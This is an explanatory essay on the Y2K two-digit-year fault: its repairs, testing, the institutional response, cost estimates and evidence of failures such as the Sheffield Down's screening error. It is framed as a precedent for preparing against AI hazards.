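# Y2K remediation as a precedent for preparing against AI hazards

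## The two-digit year fault and the ways it was repaired

Y2K, short for "year 2000", refers to a software fault and the worldwide effort to repair it. From the 1950s on, programmers stored years as two digits, such as 67 for 1967, so their software could not tell 2000 from 1900. During the 1990s, governments and companies searched their systems for the fault and repaired or replaced the affected ones. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion, a range he calls poorly evidenced. Little failed on 1 January 2000, and people have argued since over whether the repairs prevented serious harm or were mostly unnecessary.

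Y2K interests people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the world prepared for a technical hazard before it struck. The obvious weakness of the comparison is that Y2K had a known date, while the worst harms that AI systems might cause or help people cause do not. What, then, can Y2K teach about preparing for a hazard without a known date?

A systemic hazard is one that can make many connected or similar systems fail together. Thomas, who led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and so had a professional stake, thinks this risk of joint failure set Y2K apart from ordinary software errors. Lead time is how long a defence takes to work after the decision to start it. Warning time is the interval between a credible warning and the hazard's arrival. A defence started at the warning will be ready in time only if its lead time is shorter than the warning time.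 A dangerous-capability evaluation, or "capability test" for short, is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm.

### The fault and its variants

The two-digit year is older than the commercial computer. Businesses and government offices ran their tabulating machines on punched cards, which typically had eighty columns and held one character in each, so it made sense to give the year two columns instead of four. The first programmers kept the practice, and had good reason to, because memory was expensive. The New York Review of Books reported in 1999 that a unit of random-access memory had cost about a million times as much in 1960. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later chaired the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had been proud of the space he saved. It "never entered our minds", he said,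 that the programs would last more than a few years.

Smith (2023), in *Y2K "Crisis"*, recounts how Robert Bemer, one of the developers of the business programming language COBOL, published warnings about the two-digit year in 1971 and 1979, but they changed nothing. By then the short year was hard to remove. A payroll or reservation database allots each item a fixed number of spaces, so widening one field means changing every program that reads it, and then the programs that exchange data with those. Programmers also kept using two-digit dates out of habit, even in new software, well into the 1990s.

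A program that stores years as two digits calculates the age of a child born in 1995 as 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, but as 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000. Some programs stop when they get a negative age, and others use it in the next calculation. The payroll software of the German Opera in Berlin calculated an age of 95, which is the result if a program drops the minus sign, and denied employees a state subsidy for families with children.

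Comparing and sorting dates go wrong for the same reason, since 00 is smaller than 99. By one story, the British retailer Marks and Spencer turned away a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as one in 1900. A system that handled future dates could therefore fail long before 2000. Specialists called the point at which this happens the "time horizon to failure", a term listed in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Year 2000 terminology* (1999). Airline reservation systems, which take bookings 330 days ahead, reached that point in 1999. Plenty of computerised equipment never reached it. Video recorders and coffee makers had no calendar, and a car that counts miles or hours since its last service does not need one.

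Personal computers had a separate hardware fault. From the mid-1980s they kept time with a battery-powered chip that advanced only the last two digits of the year. The century was stored in a separate memory location, normally set to 19. At rollover, when the clock passed from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000, the century stayed at 19 unless the machine's start-up software, the BIOS, corrected it. The DOS operating system accepted only years from 1980 to 2099, so when the BIOS supplied 1900, DOS fell back to a date in 1980. New files then sorted to the front of any list, where later processing missed them. Many of these machines could be fixed by typing in the correct date once. However, one BIOS from 1994–95 rejected every date after 1999 and reset the clock to 1994. No software could override it, so the owner had to replace the BIOS or the whole computer.

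Factories controlled equipment with the same PCs, mounted in racks, and with programmable logic controllers, which are small computers that run machinery. These controllers are one kind of embedded system, a computer built into equipment such as a lift or a pump. Most of the controllers used two-digit years, and they were hard to examine because their operating systems were usually proprietary, the devices attached to them sometimes kept their own clocks, and their control programs often had no documentation.

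Leap years were another possible source of error. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400, so 2000 had a 29 February and 1900 did not. Programmers who knew only the first part of the rule got 2000 right by luck, while those who knew the first two parts but not the third got it wrong. Thomas's teams never found a PC with this error, but simpler leap year mistakes did damage elsewhere. The controllers of one aluminium plant calculated the date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was 0. The program required a positive number, and the plant shut down with damage to its equipment.

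Programmers had also used 99 to mark the last record in a file, because it sorted to the end, and 00 to mark records that a program should skip. Real dates in 1999 and 2000 would then look like these codes. Some people expected trouble on 9 April 1999, the 99th day of year 99, which a program might store as 9999, but the day passed quietly. Another fault, usually minor, affected software that printed "19" before the number of years since 1900, so 1999 was followed by 19100.

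### The repair project and the British rules

Remediation is the work of finding, repairing or replacing, and testing faulty systems before they fail. Projects followed a common pattern. A team first listed every program and device, then assessed which ones handled dates and how a failure would affect the business. Next it made the repairs ("remediation" in the narrow sense) and put the repaired systems into service. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies by the auditors of the US Congress, adds a first phase for winning over senior management and a separate phase for validation, or testing. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), on the same agencies' progress, describes testing as the most extensive and expensive part of the job.

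Many organisations failed to complete the inventory, although it sounds like clerical work. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. With ordinary business software, many companies no longer had the latest version of the source code, the readable text a programmer needs in order to change a program. When Thomas addressed sixty IT directors from one large British group, he found none who felt sure they could rebuild their key systems without adding new errors. Their programmers had made corrections in private copies of the code without recording them, and had since left.

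Not every organisation could repair everything in time, so the 1997 guide told agencies to rank their systems by what would happen if they failed. Agencies had to convert or replace mission-critical systems and should do the same for those that supported other important functions. Marginal systems could wait.

A customer who asked a supplier whether a product was ready for 2000 also had to know what a "yes" meant. In January 1997 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a short definition, PD2000-1, which soon found its way into contracts and audit standards. BSI's *A Definition of Year 2000 Conformity Requirements* contains four rules, here in paraphrase:

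1. Whatever today's date is, it must not interrupt the system.
2. Functions that use dates must work the same way before, during and after 2000.
3. Wherever a system stores a date or passes it on, the century must be written out or must follow from an unambiguous rule.
4. The system must treat 2000 as a leap year.

BSI's notes to the second rule forbid 99 and 00 as special markers. The third rule had the largest consequences, because it lets a system keep using two-digit years as long as some fixed rule supplies the century. Gamertsfelder's *Submission on the Definition of Year 2000 Compliance* quotes the same rules from a Standards Australia publication, so they had reached Australia too. A British minister told Parliament in June 1998 that PD2000-1 was "not a standard in the strict sense" and that BSI was reviewing it after the telecommunications industry had raised questions about its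 interpretation (Hansard, 1998). BSI also advised buyers to distinguish between a supplier's claim to conform and its ability to demonstrate conformity.

### Expansion, windowing and replacement

Date expansion stored every year with four digits. Programmers widened the field in each program, file and database and converted the old records. Other organisations that shared the data had to do the same, or someone had to build a data bridge, a program that translated dates as they passed between systems. Windowing kept the two-digit years in the data, and the program inferred the century from a chosen cut-off year. The third option was to replace the old system by buying or writing a new one.

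| | Cost | Risk of error | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date expansion | High: programs, data and connected systems all change together | Large conversion effort and much testing, but unambiguous dates at the end | Permanent |
| Windowing | Low: many small changes, each of them local | Easy to overlook a place in the code; partners may choose another cut-off | Ends with the window |
| Replacement | The price of a new system, often with an overrun | New features complicate the project, and the deadline cuts testing short | Permanent if the new system uses four digits |

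Thomas writes that suppliers and consultants recommended replacement, which looks like the cleanest choice, because it earned them more, and that customers nearly always asked for new features. Some of these projects reached the deadline only partly tested and failed later, and the companies seldom mentioned the connection to Y2K. One of the rarer repairs shifted all years by 28, the interval after which the pattern of weekdays and leap years repeats.

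Windowing was the most common repair. O'Gara (2020) cites a New Scientist estimate that 80 per cent of the computers fixed in 1999 were repaired this way. The figure covers the last year of the work, when a quick method was most appealing, so the share over the whole decade may well have been lower.

Suppose the cut-off is 20. The program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. In the year 00, it correctly calculates the age of the child born in 95 as 2000 − 1995 = 5, without any change to the stored records.

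A window can cover at most a hundred years, because two digits can take only a hundred values. SAS (2020), whose statistical software uses windowing, illustrates this with an imaginary 150-year window beginning in 1950, where 00 might mean 2000 or 2100. For some data a century is too short. In 1992 a school invited Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old from Winona, in the United States, to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88". No cut-off could have distinguished her from a child born in 1988.

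A different problem arises when two organisations with different cut-offs exchange data. An insurer with the cut-off above might deal with a bank that follows the example in BSI's notes, where 00 to 50 belong to the 2000s and 51 to 99 to the 1900s. If the insurer sends the record of a customer born in 1935, with the year as 35, the bank's system reads the birth year as 2035. If the bank sends details of a loan due in 2035, again as 35, the insurer's system reads 1935 and treats the loan as decades overdue. Both programs are working as designed, and neither reports an error. If one of the firms later converts its records to four digits, the wrong century is stored in a date that looks ordinary.

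BSI anticipated this danger, and its notes require the same inference rule in every context where a given date is used. Companies that share data must therefore agree on a rule along the entire supply chain, even if some of them have never dealt with each other directly. Mismatched rules are easy to find in current software. Oracle's documentation page *Century Dates* gives a default cut-off of 50, while recent SAS releases begin their window at 1940. With these defaults, the two-digit years 40 to 50 mean 2040 to 2050 in Oracle's product and 1940 to 1950 in SAS.

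### Windows that expired

The window with its cut-off at 20 works only until 31 December 2019. The next day, the system reads the current year, 20, as 1920. It then calculates the age of a child born in 2015 as 1920 − 2015 = −95, the kind of error the repair was meant to prevent.

Splunk, whose software collects and searches the records that other computers produce, ran into this limit. Its customer notice, *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020*, traces the fault to a file of patterns that the software used to recognise dates. The patterns accepted two-digit years only if they began with 9, 0 or 1, which covers 1990 to 2019. From 1 January 2020, an unpatched system that had to work out timestamps for itself would assign wrong ones to incoming data. Searches could then return wrong results, and the system could discard data too early or too late.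 Customers could not correct the timestamps afterwards and had to install the patch and load the data again.

Splunk was founded in 2003, so somebody wrote this window after years of worldwide work on Y2K, and it would work for less than two decades. The corrected patterns that Splunk published for customers to enter by hand add the digit 2 to the list, which extends the window to 2029.

SAS has had to move its window repeatedly. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999) reports that the company changed the default start from 1900 to 1920, so that its software would read 15 as 2015. The version released in 2013 started at 1926, and later versions start at 1940. In January 2026, Hemedinger (2026), who manages the SAS user forum, reminded customers still using older versions that the 1926 window had also run out. One customer replied that the new setting had fixed an error in "business-critical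 processing". SAS's *Problem Note 65128* reports that another SAS product, for risk management, stored the year as two digits and turned 31 March 2026 into 31 March 1926.

Not every failure of January 2020 belongs on this list. New York parking meters began to refuse cards on New Year's Day because the operator had failed to update an anti-fraud setting, which may have had an expiry date unrelated to two-digit years. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* reported the case as a kind of second Y2K.

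Dylan Mulvin, a media scholar whom O'Gara quotes, calls windowing "the worst of all possible solutions" because it only postponed the problem. This seems too harsh, since a company with a year to go and a system it meant to retire by 2010 had little reason to pay for expansion. The real weakness is that the repair depended on someone remembering it twenty years later. According to Thomas, nobody knows how many systems still in use are approaching the end of their window.

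### Setting the clock forward

After making thousands of changes, a repair team had to check whether the system worked. The clock-forward test did this directly. The team set the system's clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watched what happened. Staff at the Millennium Dome in London started theirs at 23.55. When Chrysler tested an entire car plant this way in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out.

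Testing a system by setting its clock forward could itself cause harm. Microsoft's *Windows Operating System Interactions with BIOS and Real Time Clock* told users to take the machine off the network, close all applications and switch off any service that synchronises the time. Digital, the maker of the OpenVMS operating system, warned that a large jump in the clock disrupts many programs whether or not they have a Y2K fault. GAO advised agencies that they might need a separate test facility to keep the tests away from live systems. Testers also had to move the data forward. If they set the clock to 2000 but left the accounts as they stood in 1998, every unpaid bill would look long overdue, and a real date error would be hard to spot among the false ones.

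A system could get through a simulated midnight without failing and still contain faults. The test covered only what the system did while its clock was set to a false date, so routines that ran at the end of the quarter or on 29 February needed separate tests. Digital told its customers that testing could not replace reading the code. A system could also pass when tested alone and then fail on a date it received from outside. IBM's procedure, which GAO presented as an example, therefore started with a single module, then moved to linked modules, the complete system and finally live operational data.

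Despite these limits, the test let engineers bring on the rollover early, whereas people who prepare for an earthquake or an epidemic cannot trigger one to test their preparations. Anyone with access to the clock could enter the date that triggered the rollover. A company could do this in 1997, in one building, on a day when it had the staff to deal with the result, and then set the clock back and repair what had failed.

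## How a fixed date turned warnings into worldwide work

In the autumn of 1977, a young Canadian named Peter de Jager took a job as a computer operator at IBM. According to Time magazine, he was entering the date to start up a banking system, and as he typed 77 he began to doubt that the system could tell one century from another. He told his manager that it would not work in 2000, and the manager laughed. In a 2023 documentary, de Jager remembered the manager telling him to relax because nothing would happen for another 23 years, and said he took the advice. Knowing exactly when the trouble would come was the manager's reason for doing nothing. The story seems to rest on de Jager's memory alone, though it fits with how people derided Robert Bemer's warnings.

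De Jager returned to the subject in September 1993 with "Doomsday 2000", a three-page article in the trade paper Computerworld. He compared his profession to a driver who sees the car ahead and can no longer avoid hitting it. Technical staff understood the problem well before their superiors did. Thomas quotes a parliamentary briefing on a May 1995 British survey of 535 public and private organisations. The survey found that 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with only 15 per cent of senior managers, who controlled the money. Just 8 per cent of the organisations had done a full audit.

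An early start was possible. By December 1996, when the briefing appeared, the New York Stock Exchange had completed its seven-year, $30 million project, so it must have begun around 1989, four years before de Jager's article.

### Reasons for a late start

In *Reflection on Y2K*, Young (2000), who managed Y2K projects for nearly three years, would bet that more than half of all companies started at least a year too late. This is one practitioner's guess, based on his own work and conversations with colleagues at several firms, but he is specific about the excuses he heard.

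The most common reason for delay was money. Y2K work brought in no revenue, so companies that started late often did not make it their first priority until 1999. James A. Jones, a Y2K consultant quoted in gihyo.jp's *Pacific Connection*, called it an unplanned expense outside the budget and said "it has no sponsor". Other companies thought the problem was someone else's. Those whose systems only passed dates along left it to the banks and insurers. Those that had just bought new systems assumed they were safe, though Young came across a system written in 1999 that still used two-digit years.

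Some executives planned to hire contractors later. Prices kept rising while they waited, and some contractors eventually refused new orders because they could no longer finish in time. Some firms believed they had started early enough, but then spent months finding out what hardware and software they owned.

None of these excuses involved doubt about the date. Every company knew its warning time to the day, but it could learn its lead time, or how long the repairs would take, only by starting the inventory. A company that delayed the inventory because 2000 was far away also delayed finding out that it had too little time to finish the repairs.

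Awareness of the problem did not ensure that organisations prepared for it. The Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Year 2000 Problem* (1997) draws on questionnaires that 74 government agencies completed after a survey in June of that year. All of them said they were aware of the problem. About half had begun planning in June 1996, when a central technology office first raised it with them, but few had tested their systems comprehensively or had plans for a failure. Most had left the project to their IT unit, so many gave too little attention to suppliers and to equipment outside that unit's control. The auditors concluded in December 1997 that it might already be too late for some agencies to reduce their risks substantially.

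### Pressure from auditors, customers and card companies

Company boards began to act on Y2K when their auditors asked about it. By 1997, Thomas reports, most audit firms had written to their clients about the problem. Auditors normally approve a company's accounts on the assumption that it will stay in business, and a company whose essential systems stopped in January 2000 might not. They therefore wanted certification that all business-critical systems and equipment would work through the rollover. Even boards that had ignored their own IT managers had to respond, because without approved accounts they would have a problem long before 2000.

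The letters set off a chain of requests. To satisfy its auditor, a company had to get assurances from its suppliers or, failing that, repair or replace the equipment. Customers applied similar pressure through contracts. In 1998, one client of Young's employer insisted on adding test dates to its contract when renewing it, and could have cancelled if the company had missed them. Thomas writes that some suppliers abused the demand for certificates by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to buy the new model.

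Visa had a more immediate reason to act. Cards issued in 1997 could expire in 2000, and about 10 per cent of shop terminals rejected an expiry year of 00. Visa first asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards, then prepared to fine banks that could not process them. At that point about 1.3 million outlets worldwide still could not do so, including 40,000 in Britain. The size of the fines is uncertain. In his lecture, Thomas gives a maximum of £10,000 a month, but the press report he quotes gives a range of £600 to £100,000 a month, depending on the volume of business. Either way, the banks faced monthly fines that would start years before 2000 and continue until they fixed the fault.

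Managers acted on Y2K under pressure from regulators, industry groups, insurers and auditors as well as the media, according to Harihareswara (2019). In *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change*, she examined another internet user's claim that managers had acted only because the public panicked, and found it too simple. People inside companies also had to be convinced that neither doomsayers nor an IT department seeking influence had exaggerated the threat. Harihareswara is a software consultant who spent a few hours with the academic literature, and she presents her work as a brief survey. Her finding agrees with Thomas, who counts the power of audit standards and regulation to get a board's attention among the main lessons of Y2K.

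### Public bodies and two American laws

Governments were hardly quicker than companies. In Britain, the Deputy Prime Minister wrote to all departments in June 1996 to ask how prepared they were. The trade ministry, the employers' federation CBI and a software industry association then sponsored Taskforce 2000 to alert the private sector. The 1996 briefing dates this to July, but Thomas says late 1996. The Labour government elected in 1997 wanted a body with full government backing and more money, so it founded Action 2000, whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million. Taskforce 2000 continued alongside it. In 1998 the government also set aside £70 million to help small and medium-sized firms gain the skills to assess and repair their systems.

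The US government "was slow initially", according to GAO's review of the whole effort, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). An interagency working group met from late 1995, and a House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing in April 1996. The subcommittee later graded each agency on a report card, and according to the Department of Energy, the grades got senior managers' attention. Congress held more than a hundred hearings on Y2K within four years.

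In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen, who met the senior managers of lagging agencies every month. The Council had no direct control over private companies, so it formed more than 25 working groups, one for each sector of the economy. Through them it worked with over 250 organisations to collect information and plan for failures. The Senate set up the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which held hearings on power, health care, telecommunications and other sectors. It disbanded on 29 February 2000, the last of the well-known risky dates, and its *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) carries the same date.

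Companies were reluctant to tell these bodies, or each other, what they had found. A company that called a product safe might be sued if it failed, and competitors worried that sharing information could violate antitrust law. Young recalls that lawyers or a communications department had to approve every outside statement. The US securities regulator had reminded listed companies that the disclosure rules covered Y2K, but their March 1998 filings contained little about it, and some left it out as immaterial.

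Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which gave limited legal protection to companies that shared information about their readiness. The President's Council credited the Act with opening up the exchange of information. Several large telecommunications companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional conferences for local distributors on embedded chips and test methods. The Council chose these examples, and nobody seems to have measured how much the Act increased disclosure. A second law, the Year 2000 Readiness and Responsibility Act of 1999, set procedures and limits for lawsuits over damage from Y2K failures.

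Fear of lawsuits pushed some companies to act. Young describes boards that did nothing until they discovered that directors could be personally liable for failing to take proper care. But the same fear kept companies from publishing test results that would have saved others work. The Disclosure Act addressed this problem only fifteen months before the rollover.

International coordination came later still. In 1998 the United Nations called on all countries to prepare, and that December it brought together national coordinators from over 120 countries. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) opened in February 1999 under UN auspices, with money from the World Bank. When the coordinators met again that year, over 170 countries sent representatives.

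The table lists the main steps. Its last column counts the months from each step to January 2000.

| Date | Step | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | De Jager publishes "Doomsday 2000" | 76 |
| May 1995 | In a British survey, 8% of organisations have done a full audit | 56 |
| April 1996 | US Congress holds its first hearing on Y2K | 45 |
| July 1996 | Taskforce 2000 starts in Britain | 42 |
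| January 1997 | BSI publishes its definition of conformity | 36 |
| February 1997 | GAO adds Y2K to its list of high-risk areas of government | 35 |
| February 1998 | Clinton creates the President's Council | 23 |
| April 1998 | US Senate sets up its special committee | 21 |
| October 1998 | US Congress passes the Disclosure Act and votes emergency money | 15 |
| February 1999 | International Y2K Cooperation Center opens | 11 |
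| July 1999 | US law limits lawsuits over Y2K failures | 6 |

The US auditors declared the problem high-risk only after more than half the time between de Jager's article and the rollover had passed, and most of the bodies and laws date from the final two years.

### Working backwards from January 2000

Once an organisation took the work seriously, the date gave it a schedule. According to Thomas, most companies set an internal deadline of December 1998, which left a year for testing. In Young's experience, testing took 50 to 80 per cent of the total effort, because teams had to test unchanged systems as well as changed ones. Even December 1998 was too late for systems that handled dates more than a year ahead.

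The GAO guide of September 1997 applied the same reasoning to the US government under the heading "Immovable Deadline and Fixed Schedule". Agencies needed roughly eighteen months to test their repaired systems and put them into service, so they had to finish the repairs by mid-1998 and the assessment well before that. By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 major departments and agencies had finished assessing their systems. The other twelve accounted for about 70 per cent of the estimated cost.

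More than two years before the rollover, GAO could therefore show that the government was behind schedule. Without an end date, the same figures would have meant little, because nobody could have said whether an agency halfway through its assessment was early or late.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, used the schedule to sort the agencies into three groups. In its second quarterly report of 1997, it judged that eight were making sufficient progress, had concerns about twelve, and judged that four had given insufficient evidence of progress. The slower agencies later had to report every month instead of every quarter.

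In December 1997 OMB also brought its own deadlines forward. Agencies now had to finish repairs by September 1998 instead of December, and put the repaired systems into service by March 1999 instead of November. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the March deadline, but the other 11 still had nine months to recover before 2000, rather than the month or so the old timetable would have left them.

In May 1997, federal agencies reported that 21 per cent of their critical systems were ready for 2000. The share rose to 79 per cent in February 1999 and 93 per cent in the next quarter, according to White House figures for that quarter. In mid-December 1999, Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) reported the final result. These percentages come from the agencies' own reports and exclude systems the agencies did not class as mission-critical, so they are better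 evidence of the pace of the work than of its quality.

As the deadline approached, planners paid more attention to what would happen if repairs failed. In March 1998, Joel Willemssen of GAO said more agencies were worried about running out of time (Nextgov, *GAO offers guidelines for contingency plans*, 1998). He wanted contingency plans even from agencies that expected to finish, because no repair could be fully guaranteed. OMB later asked for such plans by June 1999. It also named lead agencies for 43 programmes that the public depended on, such as food stamps and Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people. Each lead agency was asked to announce by the autumn that its whole programme was ready, including the parts run by outside partners. Route Fifty had predicted in March that many agencies would be testing until the last minute.

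The date also made it easier to demand an exceptional effort, because people accept one more readily when they know when it will end. In an interview in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000), Anne Reed, chief information officer of the US Department of Agriculture, said that the breakthrough came when managers understood that programmes would stop unless they attended to the problem. Agencies rehired retired staff without the usual cut in pay or pension and could offer retention bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary to groups of programmers who might otherwise leave. Many agencies put off other projects, including work on computer security. Deloitte, Thomas's firm, rented an aircraft hangar and local hotels for consultants working on General Motors' systems in Europe.

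For most of the period, the known date delayed action because there always seemed to be time. But it also made clear who was late while they could still catch up, and it justified the money and overtime they needed. By 1999, late starters also had help from tools that had cut the cost of repairing a line of code to a few cents, and from suppliers that had already corrected many products at the request of earlier customers.

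When GAO proposed in 2000 that the government manage its other computing problems the same way, OMB had reservations. It said Y2K had been much simpler than computer security because it was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, while security threats keep changing. It also said Y2K had required no long-term research. GAO accepted that Y2K was unique and finite but maintained that other problems needed the same sustained leadership. Both points can be true, but OMB's is more serious for anyone planning without a date. They could copy the leadership, but the schedule that leaders used in 1997 to identify which agencies were behind depended on knowing when the work had to end.

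### How much the work cost

Estimates of the worldwide cost varied widely. De Jager first estimated $50 billion to $70 billion. The research firm Gartner later put it at $300 billion, the lower end of the range that Thomas gives. The International Y2K Cooperation Center published national spending figures from another research firm, IDC, including $34 billion for the United States, $2.5 billion for Italy and $100 million for Venezuela. It labelled these figures 1999, so they probably leave out much of the earlier work and are not directly comparable with the worldwide totals.

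Estimators commonly multiplied the number of lines of code by a price per line. Young mentions published prices from 50 cents to $3. Early budgets often relied on this formula even though nobody had done such a project before. Many companies then found it almost impossible to record their costs in enough detail to check the formula.

The US government kept better records than most, but they still have many gaps. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) reports that the 24 major agencies' estimate of their total cost rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999. The Department of Health and Human Services' estimate rose from $91 million to $1.1 billion. The estimates probably rose partly because agencies that had not finished their assessments in 1997 did not yet know how much they had to repair. Congress approved $3.35 billion in emergency funding in October 1998,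 and in December 1999 OMB expected a final cost of $8.4 billion.

Much of this total is estimated, even for work that agencies had already done. When GAO asked the 24 agencies how they had tracked their costs for 1996 to 1998, nine said they had not recorded actual Y2K costs separately, and three gave no information. The Department of the Interior said nobody had required it to. OMB's totals were also several hundred million dollars lower than the sum of the agencies' own reports. OMB excluded some Treasury and Department of Transportation spending that came from the emergency Y2K money but that it considered unrelated to Y2K, and it did not explain all of the difference. In Australia, fewer than half of the agencies in the 1997 audit could say what the whole job would cost.

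It was also unclear what should count as Y2K spending. A company that replaced an ageing payroll system in 1998 might charge the full price to Y2K, which inflated the total, because it would have needed a new system within a few years anyway. Salaried staff also worked long hours of overtime that may never have appeared in any Y2K budget, so some of the effort was probably left out. No one recorded enough to say how large these errors were. The figure of $300 billion to $500 billion therefore indicates the scale of the spending, but it is too uncertain for a precise comparison between what the repairs cost and what they prevented.

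## The case that the repairs prevented serious failures

January 2000 would have been quiet whether the repairs had prevented a disaster or there had been little to repair. The people who did or oversaw the work are sure that the repairs prevented one. Thomas, who led Deloitte's Y2K services internationally and later audited the preparations of Britain's air traffic control service, calls Y2K a near miss. Bruce McConnell, director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, said that without repairs Y2K "would have significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world". US federal officials called the result well worth the billions it had cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000). All of them knew the work at first hand, but they were also judging a project they had helped to run.

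The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem made a more limited claim. In its final report, it judged the effort justified because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that doing less was too risky. A decision can be right given the information available at the time, even if the danger turns out to be small. Anyone who claims that the repairs prevented serious failures has to show that date faults were common, that some were in systems on which people's safety or income depended, and that without repairs so many systems would have failed at once that the available staff could not have fixed them in time.

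### What tests found before 2000

The best-known findings appear in Thomas's lecture. Most of them reached him second-hand, so the table also gives the origin of each account.

| System | Finding | Origin of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Kraft's factory controllers | Of 832 controllers, about 10% used dates, and 4% of those had faults | Advisory from the Cooperation Center, 1999 |
| Chrysler's Sterling Heights car plant, mid-1997 | With the clocks at 31 December 1999, nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks used for pay did not work | Chrysler's chairman, quoted in the Center's advisory |
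| A Swedish nuclear reactor, mid-1998 | With the clocks at 1 January 2000, the computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down | A web page about Y2K |
| Visa card terminals | About 10% rejected cards that expired after 1999 | Visa, quoted in the press |
| Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile | The field equipment that activates the missile would have stopped working | Ministry of Defence, reported by The Times in December 1998 |
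| BP's oil platforms | One error would have caused significant disruption | The consultants who found it, who worked for Thomas |
| Ships examined by the US Coast Guard | Errors would have disabled steering and fire detection | A web page about Y2K |
| Millennium Dome, London | Error messages scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them | Head of the Dome's Y2K project, speaking to Thomas |

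The Rapier and Visa findings are the firmest, because in both cases an organisation admitted a fault in equipment it was responsible for. Chrysler's chairman spoke publicly about his own plant but did not say how many faults there were. The stories about the reactor and the ships are anecdotes, since neither names the reactor or a ship. A reactor that shuts down when it cannot process the date has also failed safely, though the lost electricity would matter if many plants shut down on the same winter night.

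Kraft's test is the most informative, because the food company examined all 832 of its controllers and reported how many were sound. About 83 used dates, and four per cent of those, or about three, had a fault. That is roughly one in 280 of all the controllers. The errors were in a subtraction routine, and some involved the leap day. Kraft nevertheless classed every controller as mission-critical. If one failed, the company had to stop the process it controlled and destroy any food that might be undercooked. Three faulty controllers could therefore be expensive, and Kraft could find them only by checking all 832.

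Ordinary building equipment could be just as important. Heathrow Airport told Thomas, who was helping with its Y2K programme, that the airport would have to close if its lifts failed. He does not report that the lifts had a fault.

Estimates of the failure rate for embedded systems as a whole differ enormously. A British government brochure from February 1998, which Thomas cites, put the number of these systems at around 7 billion worldwide. About 5 per cent failed Y2K tests, rising to 15 per cent in factories and 50 to 80 per cent among more sophisticated systems. The Senate Special Committee reported that projections in late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate of embedded chips at 2 to 3 per cent. An analysis of tests from the last quarter of 1999 then predicted a rate of 0.001 per cent. Of 7 billion devices, 5 per cent is 350 million and 0.001 per cent is 70,000.

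Some of this gap may come from what people counted, since a complex system contains many chips and can fail because of one. The committee also does not say whether the later tests included equipment that its owners had already repaired. Even so, the early figures were probably far too high as a guide to dangerous failures. The Cooperation Center conceded in its final report that a Y2K "failure" in embedded equipment often meant incorrect management information, while the service continued. It found serious risks in only a small number of situations. The tests are therefore evidence that some critical equipment had dangerous faults, but not that such faults were widespread in power, water or telephone networks.

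Business software routinely used two-digit years, and there is little doubt that faults were common. Some caused failures well before 2000. One insurer sent out renewals for cover that ran from 1996 to 1900. In December 1999, British card terminals that HSBC had supplied to shops began rejecting cards because the terminals looked four working days ahead and did not recognise the year 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. The Center was much more definite about business software than about embedded equipment, and wrote that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs.

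It is harder to say how often a typical company found a fault that would have stopped its business. Companies reported on their own readiness, which the Senate Special Committee's first report compared to "letting students grade their own tests". Companies also kept many survey results from the public and the committee. The famous findings were therefore not a representative sample, and people are more likely to repeat a story about a locked car plant than one about a factory where nothing happened.

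### Failures at and after the rollover

Systems whose owners had not installed the repairs offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality*, John Koskinen of the President's Council cites unrepaired computers as evidence that the work was needed. The Senate committee's list of failures includes several examples. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to CyberCash's payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade to its accounting software could not open any of its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings whose control systems lacked the manufacturer's upgrades.

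The committee could not verify each incident or attribute it with certainty to Y2K. If the accounts are right, however, the repairs explain why the same products worked elsewhere. Most of the harm was inconvenience and lost business.

A failure at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield did much worse damage. Its laboratory screened pregnant women from nine hospitals for the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which rises with the mother's age. The laboratory's PathLAN software calculated the risk from a blood test and the woman's age, weight and length of pregnancy, but from 4 January 2000 it got the age wrong. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports the official inquiry's finding that, by the time the hospital discovered the error on 24 May, it had told 150 high-risk women that they were at low risk.

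Four of these women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late in pregnancy to have an abortion. Because of the software error, the women were not offered further tests in time. One of them, Jane Green, was told in February that her risk was 1 in 1,320. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks*, the corrected figure was 1 in 80. The first press reports, including The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, gave a slightly higher number of women than the inquiry did.

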